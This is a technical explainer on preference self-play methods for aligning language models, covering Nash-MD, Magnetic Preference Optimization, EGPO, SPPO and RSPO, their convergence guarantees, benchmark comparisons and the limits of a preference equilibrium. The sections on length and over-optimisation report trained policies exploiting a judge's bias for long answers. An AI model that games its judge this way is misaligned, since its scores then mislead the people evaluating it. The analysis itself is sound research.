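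Munos and colleagues also propose Nash-EMA, which is closer to fictitious play. The model plays against a network whose weights are an exponential moving average of the model's past weights. With the decay rates they tested, 0.999 and 0.9995, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 or 2,000 updates. This requires storing only one extra network instead of every past model, but averaging weights isn't the same as mixing policies. Suppose one policy picks response A 50 per cent of the time and another picks it 98.2 per cent of the time. Choosing between the two policies at random gives A 74.1 per cent of the time, while averaging their log-odds gives 88.1 per cent. In a deep network, the relation between averaged weights and averaged behaviour is even less predictable. The convergence theorem of Munos and colleagues covers Nash-MD but not Nash-EMA.

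### Magnetic Preference Optimization

Wang and colleagues start from magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm that Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each new policy maximises

P(π ≻ π_t) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t).

The reference policy pulls every update towards it, while the last term keeps each step short. If the step size is small enough relative to τ, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ per step. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) states the condition as η ≤ τ and extends the method to other penalties that curve strongly enough. With η = τ = 0.01, reducing the divergence from 50 nats to 0.1 takes about 62,000 steps, compared with 800,000 under the Nash-MD bound.

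Published comparisons of these methods can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues list online mirror descent as converging only on average, but Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that magnetic mirror descent is equivalent to online mirror descent with a step size of η/(1 + ητ). Magnetic mirror descent's last-iterate guarantee therefore also applies to online mirror descent on the regularised game, if the steps are small enough.

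To reach an equilibrium of the original game, Wang and colleagues solve the regularised game, make its equilibrium the new reference policy, and repeat. They prove that each round brings the reference policy strictly closer to the set of original equilibria, unless it has already reached one, and that the sequence converges. Their theorem gives no convergence rate for these rounds, so Zhou and colleagues list the convergence as asymptotic. However, in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later credit the method with reaching a duality gap of δ in about 1/δ² steps.

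The practical algorithm makes a simplification that matters. It replaces the reference policy and the opponent together after a fixed number of updates, and in between, the model trains against a frozen copy of itself. For an exact policy without a neural network, every update within a round then has the form

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(c · P(y ≻ π_ref)),

with c between zero and 1/τ. Each complete round is therefore one step of ordinary multiplicative weights with step size c. By the argument from Jensen's inequality, such rounds can never approach an equilibrium that uses every response. The convergence theorem assumes that the opponent changes with every update, so it doesn't cover this version.

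### Extragradient and optimistic methods

Multiplicative weights drifts because each update responds to a policy that the update itself replaces. An extragradient method makes a trial update, measures win rates against the trial policy, and then uses those win rates to update the original policy. In the three-response game, the trial policy is (0.609, 0.206, 0.185), as before. The win rates against it move the original policy to about (0.607, 0.207, 0.185), and the divergence from the equilibrium falls by 0.0007 nats instead of rising by that amount.

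The EGPO algorithm of Zhou and colleagues applies this to the regularised game, and each of its two half-steps also mixes in the reference policy. When win rates are exact, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks towards zero at least as fast as (1 − ητ)^T. With equal starting probabilities and a small enough τ, EGPO also brings the duality gap of the original game below ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Zhou and colleagues report that, of the methods they compare, only EGPO has a finite-time guarantee of last-iterate convergence in the original game.

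Both theorems require a step size η of at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of responses. With τ = 0.01 and 100 responses, reducing the divergence by a factor of 500 takes about 125,000 steps. With 10^500 responses, it takes about 10^503. The constant in the 1/ε rate also grows with N, because the number of steps is proportional to 1/η. The theorems give no guarantee above the step-size limit, but the limit may not be necessary. In the three-response game it is at most 1/7, and the example above still improved with a step size of 1.

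Extragradient methods need two rounds of comparisons for each update. Optimistic multiplicative weights avoids the extra round by reusing the win rates from the previous trial policy to make the next one. Chen and colleagues prove that it converges to an equilibrium of the original preference game, which has no penalty for moving away from a reference policy. After a burn-in period, the divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

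The theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. Chen and colleagues call this natural, but it implies that every response, including gibberish, ties with the equilibrium policy. The bound on the burn-in period is also very large. It grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest equilibrium probability and at least the square of the number of responses, N. Since the smallest probability can't exceed 1/N, the bound grows at least as fast as N^8. Chen and colleagues don't consider it tight, and the algorithm converged at a constant rate in their simulations with ten responses. But they cite a 2024 result by Cai and colleagues that the last iterate of methods of this type can converge arbitrarily slowly, even with two actions per player.

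*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) presents a mirror descent method for NLHF whose last iterate converges at a rate that adapts to how close the payoffs are to an additive form. A developer would first have to estimate this closeness to set the step size. For general payoffs, the paper reports no known way to make the last iterate converge exponentially fast without a penalty for moving away from the current policy.

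### Learning from sampled comparisons

These rates assume that the algorithm has the exact win rate of every response, but in practice it has only a sample of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues show that random errors with variance σ² leave the rate of EGPO unchanged but add up to 4σ² log(3N)/τ to the final divergence. With τ = 0.01 and 10^500 responses, keeping this term below 0.1 nats would require averaging about 1.2 million comparisons for every response at every update.

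Two papers from 2026 study how much sampling slows learning in a game with a finite table of actions. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports that if each player observes only its own payoff, the duality gap of the last iterate can shrink no faster than t^(−1/3) in expectation, or t^(−1/4) with high probability. The average of the iterates reaches t^(−1/2). The paper gives an algorithm whose last iterate also reaches t^(−1/2) if the players observe each other's actions. Reducing the gap to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds at t^(−1/2), but ten thousand times as many at t^(−1/4).

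Preference training meets this condition automatically, because the trainer has both responses in every comparison. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (September 2026) makes that connection explicitly. It claims the first high-probability guarantee that is optimal in both the number of rounds t and the number of actions d, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound it cites shrinks like d²/√t. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a game with 1,000 actions would need 10^14 rounds to bring that bound down to 0.1. These results remove the statistical penalty for using the last policy instead of the average, but the number of rounds needed still grows with the number of actions.

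### From tables to neural networks

All the theorems so far concern tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. A neural network shares its weights across responses and prompts, so raising the probability of one response changes many others. Many of the updates also require solving an optimisation problem exactly, while training a network takes a limited number of gradient steps towards the solution.

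That approximation can prevent convergence. In simulated games with 10 and 100 responses, Chen and colleagues ran ten gradient steps on each inner optimisation problem. All three methods with inner problems, including Magnetic Preference Optimization, failed to converge even after an extensive search for good settings. They took 3 to 10 times as long as the methods with single-step updates. EGPO needs only single-step updates, but its exact form requires pairs of responses drawn uniformly from all possible text. Since most of that text is meaningless, Zhou and colleagues instead drew varied responses from the current model.

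Tiapkin and colleagues analyse policies with general parameters directly, starting with the simple self-play policy gradient that is equivalent to online IPO. They show that, with exact gradients and under several assumptions, exploitability in the regularised game shrinks geometrically to a floor set by the limits of the network. The most demanding assumption is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the policy is far from a best response to itself. This rules out flat regions where training would stall at a bad policy. The penalty τ must also satisfy τm ≥ G², where m is the constant in that inequality and G measures how much the policy can change when its parameters change slightly.

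The condition on τ arises because self-play, unlike ordinary training, has no fixed target. The opponent changes with the policy, so every update also changes the best response. A strong penalty limits how far the best response can move. Tiapkin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the condition is necessary or an artefact of their proof. In their experiments on synthetic games, the exploitability of online IPO and the other baselines sometimes rose during training, which is consistent with a real instability.

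Their remedy is the proximal point method. In round k, the players look for the equilibrium of a game with the usual penalty for leaving π_ref and a second penalty of (τ/s) · KL(π ‖ π_k) for leaving the previous round's policy. A small s makes each round's game easy to solve by self-play, whatever the value of τ. Wang and colleagues move their magnet, but this method keeps the original reference policy in place, so its target remains the equilibrium of the regularised game.

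If each round's game is solved well enough, the divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 + s/2 per round, down to a floor that depends on the remaining error. Going from 50 nats to 0.1 takes 16 rounds with s = 1 and 128 with s = 0.1, which matches the ratio of penalties in one of the experiments. Each round contains many gradient steps. With τ = 0.01, the squared gradient error can be at most 5 × 10^−6 for a floor of 0.1 nats. The complete method needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons to reach an accuracy of ε in the simplest setting, without prompts, and 1/ε⁴ in the general setting with prompts. Halving the error in the general setting therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons.

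This is the closest of these theorems to real training, but it doesn't establish convergence for a language model. Tiapkin and colleagues verify the assumptions for tabular policies and for a class of parametrisations with well-behaved gradients. They don't show that transformers, the networks used in current language models, belong to that class. Their practical algorithm, Nash Prox, also replaces the separate rounds with a moving average of the model's weights, which serves as the anchor for the second penalty. It keeps three networks: the current model, the anchor and the reference policy.

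| Method | Game it solves | What converges | Guaranteed rate | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Original | Average of all policies | Exploitability of order 1/√T | Tabular |
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Current policy | KL ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)) | Tabular |
| Magnetic mirror descent, fixed reference | Regularised | Current policy | KL shrinks by 1 + ητ per step | Tabular |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization, moving reference | Original | Current policy | No rate in the theorem | Tabular |
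| EGPO | Regularised | Current policy | (1 − ητ)^T, with η below 1/(2N) | Tabular |
| EGPO, small τ and uniform reference | Original | Current policy | About 1/(ηε) steps for a gap of ε | Tabular |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Current policy | Geometric after burn-in, if an equilibrium uses every response | Tabular |
| Self-play policy gradient (online IPO) | Regularised | Current policy | Geometric with exact gradients, if τm ≥ G² | Parametrised, under assumptions |
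| Proximal point method | Regularised | Current policy | KL shrinks by 1 + s/2 per round | Parametrised, under assumptions |

Training runs on language models are far shorter than these bounds require. Wang and colleagues used three or four rounds of self-play, Tang and colleagues compared iterative methods after the third round, and Zhou and colleagues trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data. A round can contain thousands of gradient steps, so these counts can't always be compared directly with the number of steps in a theorem. They can be for self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), because each round approximates one update of multiplicative weights. After three exact updates with 10^500 possible responses, the standard bound on the average policy's exploitability is 13.9, while the maximum possible exploitability is 0.5.

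## How is preference self-play run on a real model, and does it help?

To run preference self-play, a developer samples answers from the model, scores them with a preference model, fine-tunes on the scores, and repeats this for a few rounds. The resulting models usually score higher with automatic judges than the models they started from. But training without an equilibrium objective can also improve a model when it uses the same prompts and judge, and the published comparisons don't show that seeking an equilibrium explains the remaining difference between the two methods.

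### One round of SPPO

SPPO turns multiplicative weights into an ordinary fine-tuning procedure. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, applied it to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each round had six steps:

1. Take about 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and sample five responses to each from the current policy.
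2. Compare the responses to each prompt in pairs, using PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters.
3. Average each response's probability of winning over all five responses, counting the comparison with itself as one half. This average estimates its win rate against the current policy.
4. Keep the responses with the highest and lowest PairRM scores and discard the other three.
5. Fine-tune the model to raise the log-probability of responses that win more than half the time and lower it for those that win less.
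6. Make the result the current policy and start again with new prompts.

A response certain to beat the other four gets an estimated win rate of (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9, and one certain to lose to all of them gets 0.1. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds and used none of the dataset's own responses, so PairRM was the only outside source of judgement.

The fine-tuning loss comes from the multiplicative-weights update. Nobody can apply that update to every possible response, but taking logarithms turns it into a condition on one response at a time:

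log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t,

where the normalising constant Z_t absorbs the 1/2 that the update subtracts from each win rate.

A network can learn to satisfy this condition by least squares. The loss is the average, over responses drawn from π_t, of the squared difference between the two sides. If the network brings the loss to zero for all responses, it has performed the exact update. Z_t is itself an average over responses, and estimating it takes extra samples, so Wu and colleagues replace log Z_t with η/2. The loss becomes

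average of [log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η(P̂(y) − 1/2)]²,

where P̂(y) is the estimated win rate. The target is zero for a response that ties with the current policy and 0.1η for one that wins 60 per cent of the time.

The usual alternative is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model but still assumes the Bradley-Terry model. The DPO and IPO losses depend on the two responses only through the difference between their log-ratios. Let a and b be the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, each divided by η. If the judge favours the preferred response with probability 1, the IPO loss is (a − b − 1)² and the SPPO loss is (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)². With a = −2 and b = −3, both responses have become less likely, yet the IPO loss is zero, while the SPPO loss is 12.5. Wu and colleagues consider this difference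 especially important when there is only one pair of responses per prompt.

### Where the procedure departs from the theorem

SPPO's theorem, like other guarantees for multiplicative weights, covers only the average policy, while developers use the latest one. It also assumes that the network solves each regression exactly, but each round of training was only one pass through 20,000 prompts in batches of 64, or about 310 gradient steps.

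Sampling also adds error. Suppose the judge's preferences are all-or-nothing and a response beats half of what the current policy produces. If it is compared with only four other responses, its estimated win rate has a standard error of 0.2. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, which turns this into an error of 200 nats in the regression target. The theorem also requires the average loss over everything the policy produces, but they trained only on the best and worst of five responses.

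Replacing log Z_t with η/2 is accurate in one extreme case. If a coin toss decides every preference, log Z_t approaches η/2 as the number of sampled responses grows, but every response then wins half the time and there is nothing to learn. Wu and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which all responses have a strict order. There log Z_t is log((e^η − 1)/η), which is 0.54 for η = 1 but about 993 for η = 1,000, where SPPO uses 500. The correct target for the best response would then be an increase in log-probability of about 7 nats. SPPO sets the target at 500 nats, which is impossible to reach unless the response started with a probability below 10^−217.

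An exact update with η = 1,000 would be a large step, close to a best response to the latest policy, because each additional percentage point of win rate would multiply a response's weight by e^10, or about 22,000. Self-play in which each policy is a best response to the latest one cycles in rock-paper-scissors.

In practice, SPPO behaves more like a policy gradient method, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward. At the start of a round, the log-ratio is zero and each response's gradient is proportional to P̂(y) − 1/2. Wu and colleagues note this connection and argue that the constant 1/2 is only a baseline for reducing noise, so it need not be exact. This is a good reason to expect the training to work, but the theorem still doesn't apply, because a few hundred gradient steps towards unreachable targets are not a multiplicative-weights update.

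### DNO, INPO, RSPO and SPIN

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO; Rosset et al., 2024) learns from the difference between two responses' win rates, so Z_t cancels. According to Wu and colleagues, its practical version instead used iterated DPO, which repeats ordinary DPO with new answers from the latest model. It also added GPT-4's answers to the training data and used GPT-4 as the judge. Its results therefore don't test DNO's equilibrium-seeking loss.

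Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), from Zhang and colleagues in the same year, also compares winners with losers, but it seeks the equilibrium of the regularised game. Tang and colleagues object that losses of this kind are necessary but not sufficient for the intended update, because with only a few pairs per prompt, the probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall together. If the differences were correct for every possible pair, the requirement that probabilities sum to one would determine each response's probability.

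RSPO keeps the SPPO loss and adds a penalty, λ · R(π, π_ref), for moving away from the original reference policy. SPPO compares each new policy only with the previous one, so the model can drift far from its starting point over several rounds. Tang and colleagues tried several penalties, including the usual reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), and forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Forward KL discourages the policy from neglecting responses that the reference policy gives often.

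SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, differs from preference self-play in that it uses no preference model. Zixiang Chen and colleagues (2024) have the model answer prompts from a dataset that already contains human-written answers. They label the human answer as the winner and the model's answer as the loser, even if the model's answer is better, then train on these pairs with DPO and repeat with the new model. Once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the human ones, the labels carry no information. SPIN therefore trains the model to imitate the dataset, not to reach an equilibrium of anyone's preferences.

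### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on 92,820 human comparisons. It matched human choices on a test set about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a reward model of the same size. They trained every policy for 10,000 steps from the same fine-tuned model. To compare any two policies, they had PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, judge 2,000 pairs of summaries, giving a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

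The table gives each policy's win rate against a baseline that Munos and colleagues trained with ordinary RLHF. The first column of results comes from the regularised preference model used in training, and the second from PaLM 2.

| Policy | Training preference model, with KL penalty | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, weight 0.125 on the reference policy | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.25 | 75.2% | 51.9% |
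| Nash-MD, weight 0.375 | 74.4% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.5 | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.75 | 34.0% | 28.4% |
| Plain self-play | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Best response to the starting model | 16.7% | 14.8% |
| Nash-EMA, decay 0.999, latest policy | 64.0% | 46.8% |
| Nash-EMA, decay 0.9995, latest policy | 53.1% | 32.0% |
| Nash-EMA, decay 0.999, averaged weights | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Nash-EMA, decay 0.9995, averaged weights | 67.1% | 51.0% |

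PaLM 2 preferred the best Nash-MD model to the RLHF baseline 59.8 per cent of the time and to plain self-play 59.2 per cent of the time. Both leads are well outside the margin of error for sampling summaries, but that margin doesn't include variation between training runs. The model with weight 0.25 did worse than the models with the next lower and next higher weights, which suggests that such variation could account for part of the leads. The Nash-EMA models, inspired by fictitious play, at best tied with RLHF.

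Plain self-play beat the RLHF baseline 74.1 per cent of the time by the training measure, but only tied with it when PaLM 2 judged the responses. Unlike PaLM 2's measure, the training measure includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. It also comes from the preference model that self-play had optimised, whereas the RLHF baseline had optimised a separate reward model. If Munos and colleagues had reported only the training measure, every method near the top of the table would have appeared far superior to RLHF.

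The researchers say explicitly that the experiment doesn't show whether RLHF or the Nash methods are better. The reward model and the preference model may differ in quality, and the researchers did not tune each method thoroughly. They tried five penalty strengths for RLHF and used a single setting for all the Nash methods. The experiment was meant to show that Nash-MD can train a language model, and it does.

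### SPPO against iterated DPO

Wu and colleagues compared SPPO, iterated DPO and iterated IPO more directly, using the same starting model, prompts, preference model and number of rounds for each. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own answers. Because the judge tends to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which is statistically adjusted for answer length. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 17.1 per cent, a raw win rate of 14.7 per cent and an average answer length of 1,676 characters.

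| Method | Length-controlled win rate, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Raw win rate, round 3 | Characters per answer, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO, trained alongside SPPO | 23.8%, 24.2%, 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 |
| Iterated DPO, Snorkel's model | round 3 only: 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 |
| Iterated IPO | 23.8%, 21.1%, 20.1% | 22.5% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8%, 26.9%, 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |
| RSPO, forward and reverse KL | 23.2%, 27.9%, 35.4% | 38.3% | 2,286 |

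After three rounds, SPPO was 6.2 points ahead of the DPO model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves. Snorkel, a company whose experimental setup they copied, had already released an iterated DPO model with the same starting model, prompts and judge, and SPPO was only 2.1 points ahead of it. The two DPO models differ by 4.1 points, so implementation details can matter more than the choice between DPO and SPPO. The 2.1-point lead is also close to the benchmark's noise, since a win rate of 28.5 per cent on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points if each comparison is a simple win or loss. The IPO results are less certain because the paper's text reports a win rate of 25.5 per cent, which is higher than any IPO value in its table.

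Results on other benchmarks were similar. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, SPPO scored 23.3 and Snorkel's model 20.7, up from 12.6 for the starting model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, SPPO scored 7.59, Snorkel's model 7.58 and the starting model 7.51. But on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, SPPO scored 42.7 per cent after three rounds, slightly above the starting model's 41.9, while Snorkel's model fell to 36.8 and the other DPO model to 32.3.

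SPPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 22.9 to 38.8 per cent, above the 35.3 per cent scored by the first version of GPT-4. However, the Llama model's GSM8k score fell from 75.9 to 74.9. AlpacaEval evidently measures appeal to the judge more than general ability. These 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, since far stronger models have replaced both the models tested and the judge.

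Tang and colleagues reported the largest improvement, in a 2026 paper that kept the same prompts, judge and number of rounds. RSPO reached 35.4 per cent with Mistral-7B and 43.7 per cent with Llama-3-8B, but with the smaller Gemma-2-2B it improved on SPPO only slightly, from 50.5 to 51.8 per cent. The penalty's type and strength varied with the starting model, and Tang and colleagues took the iterated DPO results from the SPPO paper without giving DPO the same extra penalty and tuning. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the penalty helps SPPO, but only weak evidence that self-play is better than well-regularised iterated DPO. SimPO, an offline method that doesn't generate new answers each round, scored 32.1 per cent in the same comparison, between SPPO and RSPO.

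Tiapkin and colleagues describe Nash Prox as competitive on synthetic games and in training language models, which is a more modest claim than one might expect from the theory.

### Length, over-optimisation and shared judges

Answer length accounts for much of the difference between the methods. SPPO and Snorkel's DPO model had similar raw win rates, 31.0 and 30.2 per cent, but SPPO's answers were 21 per cent shorter, which explains most of its lead after length control. Under iterated IPO, answers grew 65 per cent longer over three rounds, while the length-controlled win rate fell after the first round.

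IPO's third model beat SPPO's when Wu and colleagues used PairRM as the judge. PairRM supplies the payoffs in this game, so IPO was the better player by the game's own measure. GPT-4-Turbo, however, ranked it far lower, and Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long answers. PairRM also rated the newest DPO and IPO models above their predecessors, while GPT-4-Turbo's length-controlled ratings of both fell between the second and third rounds. This is over-optimisation of the judge, in which the training score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has begun to fall. An exact equilibrium of PairRM's preferences would include whatever length bias PairRM has.

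Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO did not over-optimise. They used PairRM to pick one of 16 answers per prompt from the final model, which raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.5 to 32.1 per cent, so PairRM could still identify answers that GPT-4-Turbo preferred. But Tang and colleagues found a later decline when they extended SPPO to nine rounds. The third model was the best, at 29.2 per cent. Reusing prompts could partly explain the decline, because the dataset provided only three separate batches. A reverse KL penalty reduced the decline.

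The reverse KL penalty also made answers more varied, which was less expected. Tang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much their wording overlapped using self-BLEU, which is lower for more varied answers. Over three rounds of SPPO, the score rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.758. With the penalty, it fell from 0.747 to 0.691, probably because the original model had several good ways to answer and the penalty kept the policy from abandoning them.

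Using separate judges for training and testing catches some of these problems, but the separation is often incomplete. DNO used GPT-4 for training, so a test with a GPT-4 judge would partly measure how well the model had learned that judge's preferences. SPPO did not use GPT-4 in training, and the researchers chose its settings by PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. But PairRM and GPT-4-Turbo can share a bias, such as favoring long answers, that changing the judge would not reveal. The main results in these papers come from automatic judges, cost models and benchmarks with known answers, not from new human comparisons.

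### Fresh answers or an equilibrium?

In each round, SPPO trains on answers from the latest version of the model. This on-policy data can help because the judge evaluates mistakes the model currently makes, whereas a fixed dataset may contain mistakes the model no longer makes or never made. Iterated DPO has the same benefit but no equilibrium guarantee.

The first round suggests how much this source alone can contribute, because there are no past versions to play against yet and all the methods use samples from the same starting model. DPO and IPO each gained 6.7 points and SPPO gained 7.7, which is two thirds of SPPO's total improvement. The methods separated only in later rounds, when SPPO gained another 3.7 points, DPO lost 1.5 and IPO lost 3.7.

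Those later differences do not match which methods are designed to find an equilibrium. Wu and colleagues state that SPPO and IPO can both find a Nash equilibrium by design when repeated, and that DPO has no such guarantee. Yet IPO finished below both DPO models. Wu and colleagues attribute SPPO's advantage over IPO to the form of its loss, which controls each response's probability separately, and this explanation does not involve equilibrium.

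Estimating the game's payoffs more accurately also made little difference. When Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the two responses they kept, rather than all five, the final length-controlled win rate was 28.3 per cent instead of 28.5. The raw win rate dropped more, from 31.0 to 28.2 per cent, but the answers were also shorter. Using PairRM to choose the best of 16 answers from the starting model, without any further training, raised the length-controlled win rate from 17.1 to 22.5 per cent, nearly half the gain from three rounds of SPPO.

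Two experiments suggest that the choice of opponent matters. In the summarisation study, the model trained as a best response to the starting model also learned from its own fresh answers, but its opponent never changed. PaLM 2 preferred this model's summaries to the starting model's 94.3 per cent of the time, but the model lost badly to every other trained model. Munos and colleagues suggest that it had learned to exploit how the preference model judged comparisons with that one opponent. Another possible cause is that a weak opponent soon provides little training signal, because a policy that already wins nearly every comparison has little to gain from improving further.

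A moving opponent solves that problem, but so does training on scores from a reward model. A reward model can still distinguish a good summary from a better one when both would easily beat the starting model. The RLHF baseline, which had no opponent, beat the starting model 99.0 per cent of the time and tied with plain self-play. Self-play may therefore be necessary when the judge can only compare answers, but have no advantage over training with scores.

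Wang and colleagues ran the other experiment, on safety. They trained Gemma-2B with Magnetic Preference Optimization for three rounds, and trained another copy on the same number of prompts without self-play. GPT-4o compared both with the starting model:

| Version | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 51.8% | 21.7% | 26.5% |
| After round 2 | 69.9% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| After round 3 | 79.5% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
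| Without self-play | 30.1% | 15.7% | 54.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 questions, but the gap is too large to be sampling noise. A cost model, which assigns lower scores to safer answers, gave a more mixed result. On prompts from one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the average cost was 6.37 before training, −4.18 after training without self-play, −3.76 after one round of self-play and −11.38 after three. Training without self-play was slightly better than one round of self-play on that dataset, but it used three times as many training prompts.

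Wang and colleagues conclude that without self-play a model overfits to its opponent. But their method also moves the reference policy along with the opponent, so the self-play model could get much further from its starting point before the KL penalty constrained it. Performance fell when they kept the reference policy fixed, so some of the benefit must come from moving it. Tang and colleagues found that SPPO improved when they tied it more closely to the original model. The two findings are compatible if the KL penalty was initially too strong in Wang and colleagues' method and SPPO was initially constrained too weakly, but then both findings are more about the strength of the penalty than about self-play.

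The gains outside safety were small. Over four rounds with Llama-3-8B, the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a collection of six benchmarks, rose from 33.16 to 33.95. Instruction following and general reasoning improved slightly, but the score on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, fell from 42.3 to 40.9.

To measure the effect of the equilibrium objective, an experiment would have to vary only the opponent and keep the loss, prompts, judge and reference policy the same. One model would train against its latest version, another against a mixture of its past versions, and a third against the starting model, and all three would generate fresh answers throughout training. The summarisation study comes closest to this design. It found that training against a mixture of the current policy and a little of the reference policy worked best.

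## What does a preference equilibrium guarantee?

An exact equilibrium of the preference game guarantees only that no other policy beats it more than half the time under the preference model used in training. If P̂ is that model and π* is the equilibrium policy, then P̂(π' ≻ π*) ≤ 1/2 for every policy π'. The guarantee weakens if the model predicts people's preferences inaccurately or if training includes a KL penalty. Even when neither applies, it only rules out another policy being preferred in a majority of comparisons, and a developer might care about more than that.

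The limit of one half applies to an average over the policy's random answers. In the game with three types of annotator, the equilibrium policy ties on average with a rival that always answers y2, but it loses 61.7 per cent of the time when it draws y1.

The limit is also an average over prompts. This makes no difference at an exact equilibrium, because a rival that could gain on one prompt could raise its average by changing its answer to that prompt alone. At an approximate equilibrium, however, an average exploitability of 0.01 can include the maximum exploitability of 0.5 on 2 per cent of the prompts.

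### Errors in the preference model

Suppose that, for every prompt and every pair of responses, the learned probability is within ε of the true one, P. A win rate is an average of such probabilities, so it also changes by at most ε:

P(π' ≻ π*) ≤ P̂(π' ≻ π*) + ε ≤ 1/2 + ε.

The same reasoning applies to a policy that is only close to equilibrium. Its exploitability under people's true preferences exceeds its exploitability under the model by at most ε. If ε is 0.05, no rival can beat an exact equilibrium policy more than 55 per cent of the time.

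However, ε must bound the model's error on every pair of responses. Developers usually measure how often a preference model agrees with people on held-out comparisons, which is an average over typical answers. A model can do very well on that test and still have a large ε. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, and the model is exactly right about every pair except those that include one particular piece of nonsense. People prefer each other response to the nonsense 90 per cent of the time, but the model predicts that they prefer the nonsense 90 per cent of the time. The model is then wrong about 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2 per cent. Yet the equilibrium policy under this model always answers with the nonsense, and its true exploitability is 0.4.

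Equilibrium-seeking makes such errors more likely to matter, because it moves probability towards responses that the preference model rates too highly. Tang and colleagues warn that a small preference model such as PairRM may be inaccurate on responses unlike its training data, and that self-play without a penalty then over-optimises it.

The bound requires accuracy only on pairs that include one of the equilibrium policy's answers. A developer could therefore collect new human comparisons after training, each including one of the finished policy's answers. This would immediately catch the nonsense in the example. It would not establish the bound, though, because the other answer in each pair could be anything, and people can compare only a few of the possibilities.

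### The KL penalty

Munos and colleagues introduce the KL penalty partly because of these errors: a preference model may be more accurate on the kind of answers that the reference policy gives. The penalty changes the guarantee. The regularised equilibrium π*_τ scores at least one half against every rival once both players have paid their penalties:

P(π*_τ ≻ π') − τ · KL(π*_τ ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref) ≥ 1/2.

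The two players' win rates sum to one, so

P(π' ≻ π*_τ) ≤ 1/2 + τ(KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π*_τ ‖ π_ref)).

The equilibrium policy still loses no more than half the time to any rival that stays as close to the reference policy as it does. With τ = 0.01, a rival that is 5 nats further from the reference policy can win up to 55 per cent of the time. At 50 nats further, the limit reaches 100 per cent, so there is no longer any guarantee.

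A rival can exceed the limit of 50 nats just by always answering a prompt with the same fairly ordinary paragraph. Its divergence on that prompt is then minus the logarithm of the paragraph's probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives each token a probability of 0.6, a paragraph of 100 tokens has a divergence of 51 nats.

The limit is a ceiling, and the real win rate may be much lower. In the three-type game with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the formula allows a rival that always answers y1 to win 60.9 per cent of the time, but it wins only 51.8 per cent. An exact formula is available because π*_τ is its own best response, and under a KL penalty the best response to any opponent is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ opponent)/τ). Taking logarithms gives

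P(y ≻ π*_τ) = 1/2 + τ(log(π*_τ(y) / π_ref(y)) − KL(π*_τ ‖ π_ref)).

The formula shows that the answers that can exploit the equilibrium policy are very good ones that the reference policy almost never gives. Suppose the reference policy gives such an answer with probability e^−60, and the answer beats the equilibrium policy 90 per cent of the time. With τ = 0.01 and a divergence of 5 nats, the equilibrium policy multiplies the answer's probability by e^45. It therefore still gives the answer with probability only e^−15, or about once in 3 million answers.

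A developer therefore faces a tradeoff in setting the penalty. A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to answers that the preference model scores reliably, but makes it easier to beat with good answers far from the reference policy. If there is both preference-model error and a penalty, their allowances add up, and the limit becomes 1/2 + ε plus the KL term.

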